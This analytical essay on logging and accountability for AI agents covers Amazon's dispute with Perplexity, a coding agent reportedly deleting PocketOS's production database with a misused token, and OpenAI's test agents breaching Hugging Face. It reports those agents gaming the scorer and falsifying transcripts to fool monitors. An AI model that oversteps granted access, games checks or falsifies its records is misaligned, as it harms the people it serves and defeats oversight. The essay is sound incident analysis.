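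A vendor like Salesforce can block an agent easily, since an administrator can cancel its token and the next call fails. Blocking is much harder on a public website like Amazon's, where Amazon has to recognise the agent first and the agent's maker can change its software the same day. Refusing the agent still gives Amazon a useful record, because its log can show when it blocked the agent and what notice the user received. If the agent later returns disguised, its maker can hardly claim not to have known about the refusal.

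Requiring agents to identify themselves makes them easier to recognize, but only if they are honest. Smith pointed out that the identifying string Perplexity declined to use would have let Amazon block it. A maker that expects its agent to be refused therefore has a strong reason not to identify it. A digital signature would prevent others from using the agent's name, but it wouldn't make an agent identify itself.

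Contract terms have become more important since August. Smith noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. But those terms bind the shopper most directly. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), customers agree on behalf of themselves, their household and "others who use any Amazon Service under your account". Amazon could read this as making the shopper answerable for the agent, but it would gain little by punishing a paying customer for Perplexity's design. To win against Perplexity, it would have to show more, for instance that Perplexity had accepted the terms or induced shoppers to break them.

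Amazon has more contractual control over the businesses that sell through its store. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* describes a 2026 change to the sellers' agreement that added an Agent Policy. A seller's agent must identify itself as automated, follow the policy and stop as soon as Amazon asks. In its announcement, Amazon reserved the right to restrict agents "in certain instances", and PPC Land criticises the lack of any stated threshold or procedure. The same update restricted the use of Amazon's materials for developing AI. Thomson Reuters has a similar aim in its licence terms for CoCounsel, which limit where its content may go.

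A vendor can also ask the customer to confirm through a channel that the agent doesn't control, such as a notification on their phone: "Size M, express delivery, 14 euros more. Confirm?" An extra "Place your order" page would not help Amazon against Comet, because the agent can click that button too. With the notification, the vendor would have the wording, the answer and the time in its own log, and wouldn't need to trust the orchestrator's account. This is the strongest evidence of approval a vendor can get, provided that the agent can't also operate the phone. Having to confirm is a nuisance for cheap gloves, and it defeats the purpose of an agent that shops overnight. It makes more sense above a certain price, or for Weber's 15 percent discount.

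### The objection that this shuts out competitors

All of these powers can also protect a vendor's business. Amazon sells its own AI tools, and its store earns money from advertising that an outside agent may never show the shopper. Before the lawsuit, Perplexity accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition (Insurance Journal, 2025). On appeal, it argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

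Some of Amazon's complaints make the accusation more plausible. Kaba objected that Comet might skip recommendations and didn't offer to add products to an existing delivery. Amazon told reporters that agents like Muse bypass the personalisation on its pages. These objections are about losing control of the shopping experience, and they would apply equally to an agent that always identified itself and never leaked a password. Amazon has also restricted automated visitors from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Scot Wingo, whose company helps brands adapt to AI agents, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet".

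Amazon reasonably answers that agents should respect a store's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. Most businesses may choose their partners, and a store that has to handle returns has a legitimate interest in how people place orders. The comparison is less convincing for a very large store, because a shopper whose agent can't use the store has fewer good alternatives than a diner whose favourite restaurant isn't on an app.

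Salesforce can call the browser optional because its customers pay for the software whether or not they look at its pages. An agent that uses the database more heavily may even make the subscription more valuable. Salesforce's openness therefore doesn't prove that it is more generous than Amazon, which uses its pages to persuade people to buy.

Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is easier to defend than its power to exclude them. Identification doesn't burden the shopper, and it helps everyone find out later what happened to an order. The Agent Terms combine the two by requiring an agent to identify itself and to leave whenever Amazon asks. Amazon could separate them by admitting any identified agent that meets published security requirements, applying the same requirements to its own agents, and recording a reason for each refusal. It would lose some control over how people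 shop. But if agents that identify themselves can expect to be blocked, their makers will keep using shoppers' logins, and Amazon's log will keep recording the agents' actions as the shoppers' own.

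## A production database deleted by a coding agent

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent found an access token on a computer at PocketOS and used it to delete the company's live database. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to its founder, the agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud hosting company, hosted the database. That makes PocketOS the customer, Cursor the orchestrator, Anthropic the model provider and Railway the vendor. Unlike Amazon, Railway wanted agents to use its service, so this dispute is about damage, not access.

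The founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the token, the command and the deletion. It doesn't say which agent sent the command, so the identification of Cursor and Claude depends on Crane's account. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, accordingly adds "reportedly" to its entry. Leib (2026) asked both companies for comment for *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

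### From a test task to a deleted volume

The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the software where developers try out changes before users see them. When a login detail did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at Railway. It needed a token to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains. The agent then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the number of the volume that held the production database, which PocketOS's customers were using. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

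| Step | Record that shows it, and its holder | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Task: a routine job in staging | The Cursor session; PocketOS, and Cursor if it stored a copy | Crane summarised it |
| Credential: a token in an unrelated file | The session and the file, at PocketOS; the token's permissions, at Railway | Crane described it; Abdelwahab confirmed that it covered the whole account |
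| Call: `volumeDelete` | The session, and Railway's record of the request | Crane published the command; Abdelwahab confirmed that Railway carried it out |
| Effect: the volume and its backups disappear | Railway's storage records | Both posts |
| Stopgap: PocketOS restores a three-month-old backup | PocketOS's own system | Crane reported it on 25 April |
| Recovery: Railway restores the data | Railway's backup records | Crane announced it on X on 26 or 27 April; Railway confirmed it |

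Crane published the command and the agent's later explanation, but not the instruction that started the task or the steps in between. Outsiders therefore have to trust his description of the task as routine.

Accounts of how long the recovery took appear to conflict. Crane writes that he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes and got a reply, but that more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Cooper told ABC News that Railway restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and Leib quotes Crane giving the same figure. Both accounts can be true if Cooper's first reply did not start a recovery.

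The delay in restoring the data may have done more harm than the deletion. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Much of that work would have been unnecessary if Railway had restored the data on Friday.

### What the companies' logs would contain

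Railway had introduced audit logs only four months earlier. According to its announcement (Railway, 2025), each entry shows the event, the project and environment, the user and the time. An entry for this deletion could show whether Railway had filed the volume under production or staging. It would probably list the token's owner as the user, since the agent had no identity of its own.

Railway might not have kept the entry for long. According to its *Audit Logs*, it keeps entries for 48 hours on its cheapest plans, 30 days on the Pro plan and 18 months on the Enterprise plan. Crane does not say which plan PocketOS had. On a 48-hour plan, an entry from Friday afternoon would have expired on Sunday afternoon, about when the data came back.

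Cursor's standard audit log would have been little help. It covers administrative changes, such as new members and settings, and requires an Enterprise plan. A copy of Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring* from May 2026 states that the company does not log agent responses or generated code. It recommends *hooks* instead, which are small programs that a customer attaches to events in the editor. In a request on Cursor's forum, *Platform-level audit trail for agent tool call proposals and user approval decisions*, a user complains that Cursor keeps no exportable record of which tool calls the agent proposed or which the user accepted.

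A customer can fill part of this gap. Elastic attached a 280-line script to Cursor's hooks and has logged more than 13 million tool calls from over 1,100 machines since May. But the customer has to install the script before anything goes wrong, and a list of calls doesn't by itself show whether a person approved them.

### The agent's explanation as evidence

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The reply included the sentence "I violated every principle I was given", which Crane and several headline writers called a confession. It is better to treat it as text the model generated in answer to an unhappy user. The model could reread its commands in the conversation, but it had no separate record of why it had produced them. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that agents can be sycophantic, and Futurism warns that Crane's account relies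 heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

Some of the reply is still useful because an investigator can check it. The agent wrote that Crane had never asked it to delete anything, which could be checked against the original instruction. It also wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and the session would show whether it had opened any. But it claimed to have guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and an ordinary log can't show whether it did. If Cursor had saved text the model wrote before sending the command, that text would be better evidence because nobody had yet asked for an explanation, though it would still be generated text.

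The agent seems to have been wrong when it said in its reply that it had broken a rule against destructive "git" commands, which act on the version history of code. The request to Railway was not a git command, so the rule as quoted did not cover it. This matters for fault because someone who believes the confession will conclude that the rules were adequate and the model disobeyed them, while the wording suggests that this rule had a gap. The agent also quoted an instruction never to guess, which may have come from PocketOS's project rules or from Crane's angry question. Crane did not publish the question.

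An agent can also be wrong about the current state of a system. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database despite an order to change nothing. Vanlightly recounts that it then told Lemkin a rollback was impossible and the data was gone for good. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

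### The case against each company

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and defers the question of the model provider's share of the blame. He points out that Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails that can stop commands from damaging production systems. PocketOS had also chosen an expensive, highly capable model and written safety rules into its project. He also lists earlier failures. In one, in December 2025, a Cursor agent kept running commands after the user had told it to run nothing, and a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug.

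He complains that Railway's API deleted a production volume without requiring confirmation, that a token made for web domains could do this, and that the backups were in the same volume as the data. He argues that a system prompt is only advisory, so the limits have to be in the token and the delete operation. This is the strongest part of his case, and it holds regardless of why the agent acted.

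Railway replies that the request carried a valid token and that its API treated the request like one from any other script. Abdelwahab writes that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this token had the widest access available. Crane had claimed that no such limits existed. Railway's description suggests he was wrong, but a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. If the token was needed to manage the live service's web domains, it had to cover production. Abdelwahab mentions detailed permissions only for OAuth, which is meant for outside applications, so a production token for domains might still have been able to delete the production volume.

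Abdelwahab also concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Cooper was more defensive, and in his statement to ABC News he blamed a "rogue customer AI" that called a "legacy endpoint", an old route into the service. But Railway had kept that route open, and its dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo the same kind of deletion. The company evidently knew that people delete volumes by mistake, but it had not extended the protection to deletions made by programs.

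Cursor might defend itself by citing its general documentation, *Security and Privacy Hardening*, which describes security as a responsibility shared with customers, who configure the agent's controls. It advises them to add approvals, hooks and sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted area, rather than rely only on "best-effort" guardrails. Responsibility therefore depends largely on how PocketOS had set Cursor's approvals, which Crane's post doesn't specify. If someone saw the command and clicked "accept", PocketOS bears much more of the blame. If Cursor should have asked for approval and didn't, its product was defective. If PocketOS had allowed commands to run without approval, a fair judgement also depends on how clearly Cursor had explained the risk.

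Anthropic could argue that it supplied only the model, while Cursor and PocketOS decided what the model could reach. That is a reasonable point about the size of the loss, but it doesn't explain why the model deleted a volume without being asked, using a token meant for something else. The text Cursor sent to the model could help explain that. If the text had wrongly labelled the volume as staging, the mistake would look much more excusable than if it had contained a warning about production.

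PocketOS also made mistakes. It left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and it had no recent backup it could restore without Railway's help. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Railway's admission about its token page supports him on that, but a company that holds other firms' bookings should keep a recent copy of them somewhere else.

| Disputed question | Evidence that would decide it | Who would hold it |
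|---|---|---|
| Did anyone approve the command? | The approval settings and the full session | PocketOS; Cursor if it stored them |
| Did the model have reason to think the volume belonged to staging? | Everything the model received before the command | Cursor or Anthropic, if either kept the request; PocketOS in part |
| Did Railway make the token's power clear? | The token page as it looked when Crane used it | Railway |
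| Could Railway have restored the data on Friday? | Support messages and the list of available backups | Railway |

Only the first two questions concern the agent's session. Even a perfect orchestrator-side log would contain nothing about the last two, which could determine how much of the loss Railway should answer for. News reports can't replace these records. Leib's article calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", which would lead a reader to mistake two of the companies in dispute for one.

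### What changed afterwards

Railway changed its API so that every deletion now waits 48 hours and the customer can undo it. It also delays deleting backups. According to Abdelwahab, the old route had deleted the entries for the backups along with the volume, so the backups looked unavailable even though Railway could still recover the data. This helps explain why Crane believed for more than a day that the backups were gone.

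A delay is a better safeguard than an "Are you sure?" prompt that the agent could answer itself, and it also protects against faulty scripts and tired employees. But it only helps if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a little-used volume on Friday evening and nobody looks at it until Monday morning, the 48-hour delay will have passed.

Crane had asked for more, including a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete, such as one by text message, and published commitments on recovery times. Railway promises neither in its post, but it does promise to take another look at the token page. It also promotes a feature called Guardrails, which lets administrators disable certain actions. At the time, Guardrails had two policies, which restricted public web addresses and public network connections, and neither would have stopped the deletion.

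Railway also encourages customers to connect agents through its MCP server instead of leaving tokens on disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the resulting token expires quickly. This setup would have removed the token that the agent found. But an agent can still use a permitted tool for the wrong purpose, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

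Abdelwahab had written that Railway's own assistant prepares all destructive operations for the user to review. In a later complaint on Railway's forum, *Incident Report*, murphycrews describes the assistant creating an unnecessary storage area, overwriting the user's working credentials and deploying the result without confirmation. According to the post, the assistant then asked the user for the old credentials so it could repair the damage. This is one user's report, but it describes how a user can lose something important without a volume being deleted.

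### How far a complete trace settles the cause

Even if all four companies handed over all their records, an investigator could list each step in order but would still have to choose among several causes. The model decided to delete a volume, it had access to a token, the token allowed deletion, and Railway carried out the deletion immediately. Changing any one of these would have prevented the loss.

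Researchers have tested a narrower version of this problem, called *failure attribution*. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a collection of logs from failed runs in which several AI agents had worked on a task together. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that it contains 184 logs, 126 from teams that a program assembled and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-built team. The tasks came from two existing tests of general-purpose assistants. Human experts discussed each log over several rounds until they agreed which agent was responsible and which step was decisive, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success.

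Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same agent and step. They gave the model the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the mistake. Their best method identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 percent. Some methods did worse than random guessing. The models had a far more complete record than anyone has published about PocketOS. These figures are for models from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

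*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) introduces CHIEF, which organises the log by cause and effect instead of reading it as a flat list. *StepFinder* (2026) trains on artificial failures. A language model rewrites a failed run with a different mistake and records which agent made the mistake and at which step. This produces plenty of labelled examples with little effort, but an invented mistake may be easier to recognise than one that occurs naturally. *StepFinder* therefore uses the human-labelled logs from Who&When for evaluation.

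Besides exact matches, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports a score that accepts any step within a fixed distance of the right one. With a tolerance of two steps, an answer of 14 would count as correct if the experts had chosen step 12. This is sensible for a programmer, who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but too loose for assigning blame. In the PocketOS session, the agent may have opened the file with the token one step before it sent the command. The score could accept either step, although the first raises the question of why PocketOS had left the token there and the second why the model used it.

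Experts may also disagree for good reasons. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark that allows several expert views of the same failure instead of requiring one correct answer. That is closer to a commercial dispute, where a security engineer might pick the search for a token as the decisive step and a database administrator might pick the deletion. Both could be right, and a system that had to name a single step would hide the disagreement.

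An investigator could also test causes by *counterfactual replay*, changing one thing and running the task again. AgenTracer, a 2025 system used as a comparison for CHIEF, learned from such replays. For PocketOS, an engineer could build a harmless copy of the system, give the model the original instructions and run the task a hundred times. If the model deleted the volume in two runs, the April deletion would look like a rare error. If it did so in sixty, Anthropic and Cursor would have a much harder question to answer. Further runs could use a token without deletion rights, or an API with a 48-hour delay.

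The replay would need the original model version and everything Cursor had sent to the model, and those records may no longer exist. It could show that a delay would have saved the database, but not whether Railway owed PocketOS that delay, which depends on what Railway had promised and what the law required.

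## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the records behind the inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. For a week, Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym and had meant to keep them isolated. It was both the orchestrator and the model provider. PocketOS could read its own agent's session, and the pump company can download its employees' sessions, but Hugging Face was only the target, so it had no such access to the sessions of the agents that broke in.

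### How the companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut the agents off on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack and that Hugging Face had informed law enforcement. The company did not know who had run the agents or which model they used.

OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not connected them with the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it had itself been affected. Four days later, while investigating a breach of its own systems, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used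 them, and OpenAI then realised its own agents were responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

The credentials appeared in both companies' records, so they linked the two as a trace identifier would. Until then, OpenAI's much fuller record had been of no use to anyone. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

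The agents had also taken over a workspace rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face alerted Modal on 13 July, a week before OpenAI understood its part in the attack.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face used AI to analyse the more than 17,000 events it had recorded. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. It then ran an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own machines.

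*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline that covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face could not have written the timeline from its own logs alone. While stopping the attack, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the hijacked workspace, then matched them with its own. OpenAI also contributed to the timeline, according to Fortune (2026).

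Hugging Face's evidence is strongest on the damage. The agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, and some operational data about search queries. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that although the agents obtained permission to change some source code, Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it released.

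The evidence is weaker on who was acting and why. The timeline refers to "the agent", in the singular, and includes an inference that it wanted to steal the test's solutions. That was a reasonable guess, given which datasets the agents had opened.

### What OpenAI's material added

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

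| Question | Hugging Face's evidence | METR's findings from OpenAI's material |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agents? | Unknown until 20 July | OpenAI's; about 95 percent ran an unreleased research model and 5 percent GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How many? | A "swarm" of short-lived sandboxes, later "the agent" | About 1,200 on a shared message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| How did they communicate? | Traffic through its own platform and the hijacked workspace | More than 70,000 messages and files, mostly on a board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems |
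| Why? | Apparently to steal solutions | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| What damage? | Five datasets and some search data | Outside the inquiry's scope |

The difference over motive is the most instructive. To pass an exercise, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had broken into its target. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way, so they were looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test lacked that check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

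Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined the attack. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When it had to pick a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. By these labels, which the investigators did not have time to check closely, Hugging Face's guess was partly right. *Deviant Machines* (2026) treats the motive as still contested, although OpenAI's own account also describes agents that mostly held the correct flag and mistakenly believed they needed more. From Hugging Face's side, an agent looking for answers could open exactly the same files as one looking for clues about the scorer.

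OpenAI's material also matters for assigning blame. Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law Amazon used against Perplexity. Perplexity could argue that its users had entered Amazon's store, but OpenAI had started these agents itself. Intent would be harder to prove. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' instructions limited them to one specified weakness in an assigned target, and one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This supports OpenAI's position that it never ordered the attack, though it doesn't excuse poor containment. Hugging Face could not have learned of these instructions from its own logs. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on 21 July that the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems,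 companies say*, but at that point he largely had to rely on OpenAI's account.

### Three visits to get a nearly complete record

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. These covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, how the behaviour had arisen in training or OpenAI's own investigation. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

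The original plan was for the investigators to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request datasets. They received a copy of the message board and about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

On a second visit, the investigators checked the transcripts against the message board. They drew a random sample of messages from the board, picked out the 15 about the attack and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then invited the investigators back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time, the investigators located the exact action behind 93 of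 100 sampled messages and traced six more to a likely author. They concluded that they now had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

This was a good check, and OpenAI deserves credit for acting on the result. But it was possible only because the agents had left a second record of their own conversations. An investigator with only 285 selected transcripts could not easily have discovered how much was missing.

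After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI replaced the affected system, and the replacement erased an earlier message board. Replacing the system was a normal security measure, and OpenAI did not yet know about the break-in at Hugging Face. But Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the replacement, and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps between 26 June and 6 July.

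The investigators also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They had six days and more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to point out that an agent had been deceptive in submitting malicious code under a harmless description. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them but doubted that they would have noticed if it had.

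### Transcripts that the agents could falsify

The agents tampered with the orchestrator's log. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, apparently to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. All were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. A tamper-evident log would not expose such entries, because they are already false when the system writes them.

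The investigators found the successful falsifications only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, its conclusion about concealment would have been wrong on an important point.

Outsiders can't correct such errors because the complete transcripts are not public. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) acknowledges this but also misreports the figure. It states that 7 percent of attempts at falsification succeeded, but Wijk and colleagues had counted transcripts, not attempts.

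Hugging Face's own logs are valuable because they show which requests reached its servers. If a transcript showed a harmless command at the moment Hugging Face recorded an attack, an investigator would know to doubt the transcript entry.

### Anthropic's assessment of its own models

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

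Anthropic held the transcripts, chose which ones to examine and drew the conclusions. Its criticism of its own models is fairly credible, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its models' faults. Its finding on concealment needs more support, because it favours Anthropic and because the inquiry at OpenAI had shown how easily a first search can miss falsified entries. Anthropic may well be right, but an affected company could check only what had happened on its own servers.

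METR had asked for a different procedure in the summer. It wanted AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers in charge, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have since given outside evaluators a more permanent role. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members had received access similar to an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

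| Arrangement | Who chooses the material | Who may redact or delay | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's inquiry at OpenAI, August | OpenAI set the dates and supplied the data; METR could ask for more | OpenAI could redact anything not already public | METR, after several rounds of comments from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's assessment, September | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| METR staff at Anthropic, October | METR staff can look for material much as employees do | Anthropic may require narrow redactions | METR, with no veto for Anthropic |
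| OpenAI's four assessors, November | The assessors, within an agreed scope | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request a delay | The assessors |

The biggest improvement is in the first column. An evaluator already inside the company can ask for a copy of a message board before engineers erase it and doesn't have to guess which datasets exist. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that deeper access let METR state a limit on risk without its earlier caveats. METR wrote the report for its supporters, but the three visits to OpenAI back up the claim. OpenAI's November terms are weaker on access because an agreed scope can again exclude the most awkward question.

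### What confidentiality can justify

There are good reasons not to publish the transcripts in full, since they can contain stolen credentials, working attack methods and data from the companies whose systems the agents entered. Hugging Face was glad to have kept the attack data and credentials on its own machines during its analysis. It is also reasonable to delay publication until the affected companies have fixed a weakness, provided that the delay has an end date.

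OpenAI's redactions were not limited to security details. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although the private version of the report had over a hundred, and it removed details about the main model's training to protect its intellectual property. Those details could matter to anyone asking why the model behaved as it did. Wijk and colleagues partly solved the problem by stating at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Future agreements should guarantee assessors the right to decide whether to make such a statement.

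Assessors may also hold back criticism even when the company redacts nothing. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but admit that, when drafting, they took into account the risk that harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting investigators. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader argues that nobody should call the report independent because OpenAI has control over the text and future access. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, calls the same access an excellent precedent. The reader is right about the pressure on assessors but goes too far, since the report details its own gaps and includes much that embarrasses OpenAI.

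The limits on scope did more harm than the redactions. OpenAI (2026) states in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside their scope. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The public therefore has only OpenAI's own assessment of the safeguards.

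Hugging Face is not a party to any of these agreements. It would gain most from a narrower right to receive the timestamped commands that agents sent to its own servers, without the model's reasoning. The usual objections to disclosure are weak here because the secrets in those commands are mostly Hugging Face's own. The company could compare the commands with the 17,600 actions it had already reconstructed and look for any it had missed.

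## Who must keep the logs under the EU AI Act and other rules

METR's staff could study OpenAI's transcripts because OpenAI agreed to give them access. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to keep such records for AI systems it classes as high-risk, whether or not they want outsiders to read them. It divides the work between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. But the logging duties start only in December 2027, and a company has to keep a log only if it controls the log.

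### Which systems and companies the Act covers

Under the Act, the *provider* is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, publishes both definitions. For an agent, the orchestrator is usually the provider and the customer is the deployer. The company that makes the language model has separate duties under the Act, but the logging articles apply to systems, not models.

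Most office agents are probably not high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers fields such as biometric identification, education, credit scoring and policing. It doesn't obviously cover a 960-euro refund, a law firm's research memo or the coding task in which an agent deleted PocketOS's database. The Act probably wouldn't have required logs in these cases, even if they had happened in Europe after 2027.

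Hiring is on the list of high-risk uses. *Employment Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, the employment category includes targeted job advertising, CV filtering and the evaluation of candidates, and adding a human to the process doesn't by itself change the classification. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* describes the main test as material influence. If a system's output heavily influences which candidates advance, the system may be high-risk even though a recruiter formally decides. The final test may differ from the draft.

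### When the duties start

The logging rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days before that date and delayed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* still shows the old date, and other summaries may also be out of date.

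If a provider puts a system on the market before the new date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the Act's logs, while a competitor's agent released in January 2028 would need them from the start. Agents change often, and a new underlying model looks like a significant change, but the amending law doesn't mention model replacement. Providers have an incentive to launch early and describe later updates as minor.

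### What the log has to contain

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, part of its online edition of the Act, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after selling it
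- helping the deployer monitor how it operates

The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, such as one that searches for a face in a database. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. Recording who verified the result is close to recording human approval, but the requirement doesn't cover hiring. The provider of a recruitment agent must decide for itself whether the approval prompt, the recruiter's answer or the arguments of a tool call are "relevant".

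*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that a log of inputs, outputs, times and tool calls does not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share a high-risk task. It points out that many failures come from unclear delegation or from oversight that nobody really exercised. The practical point is sound, since a log may show that a manager approved 190 rejections in one click without showing whether she opened a single application. The legal argument is less certain, because Article 12 doesn't mention delegation or oversight. Its best support is the deployer's separate duty to assign competent people to oversee the system, which would be hard to check from a log that omits them.

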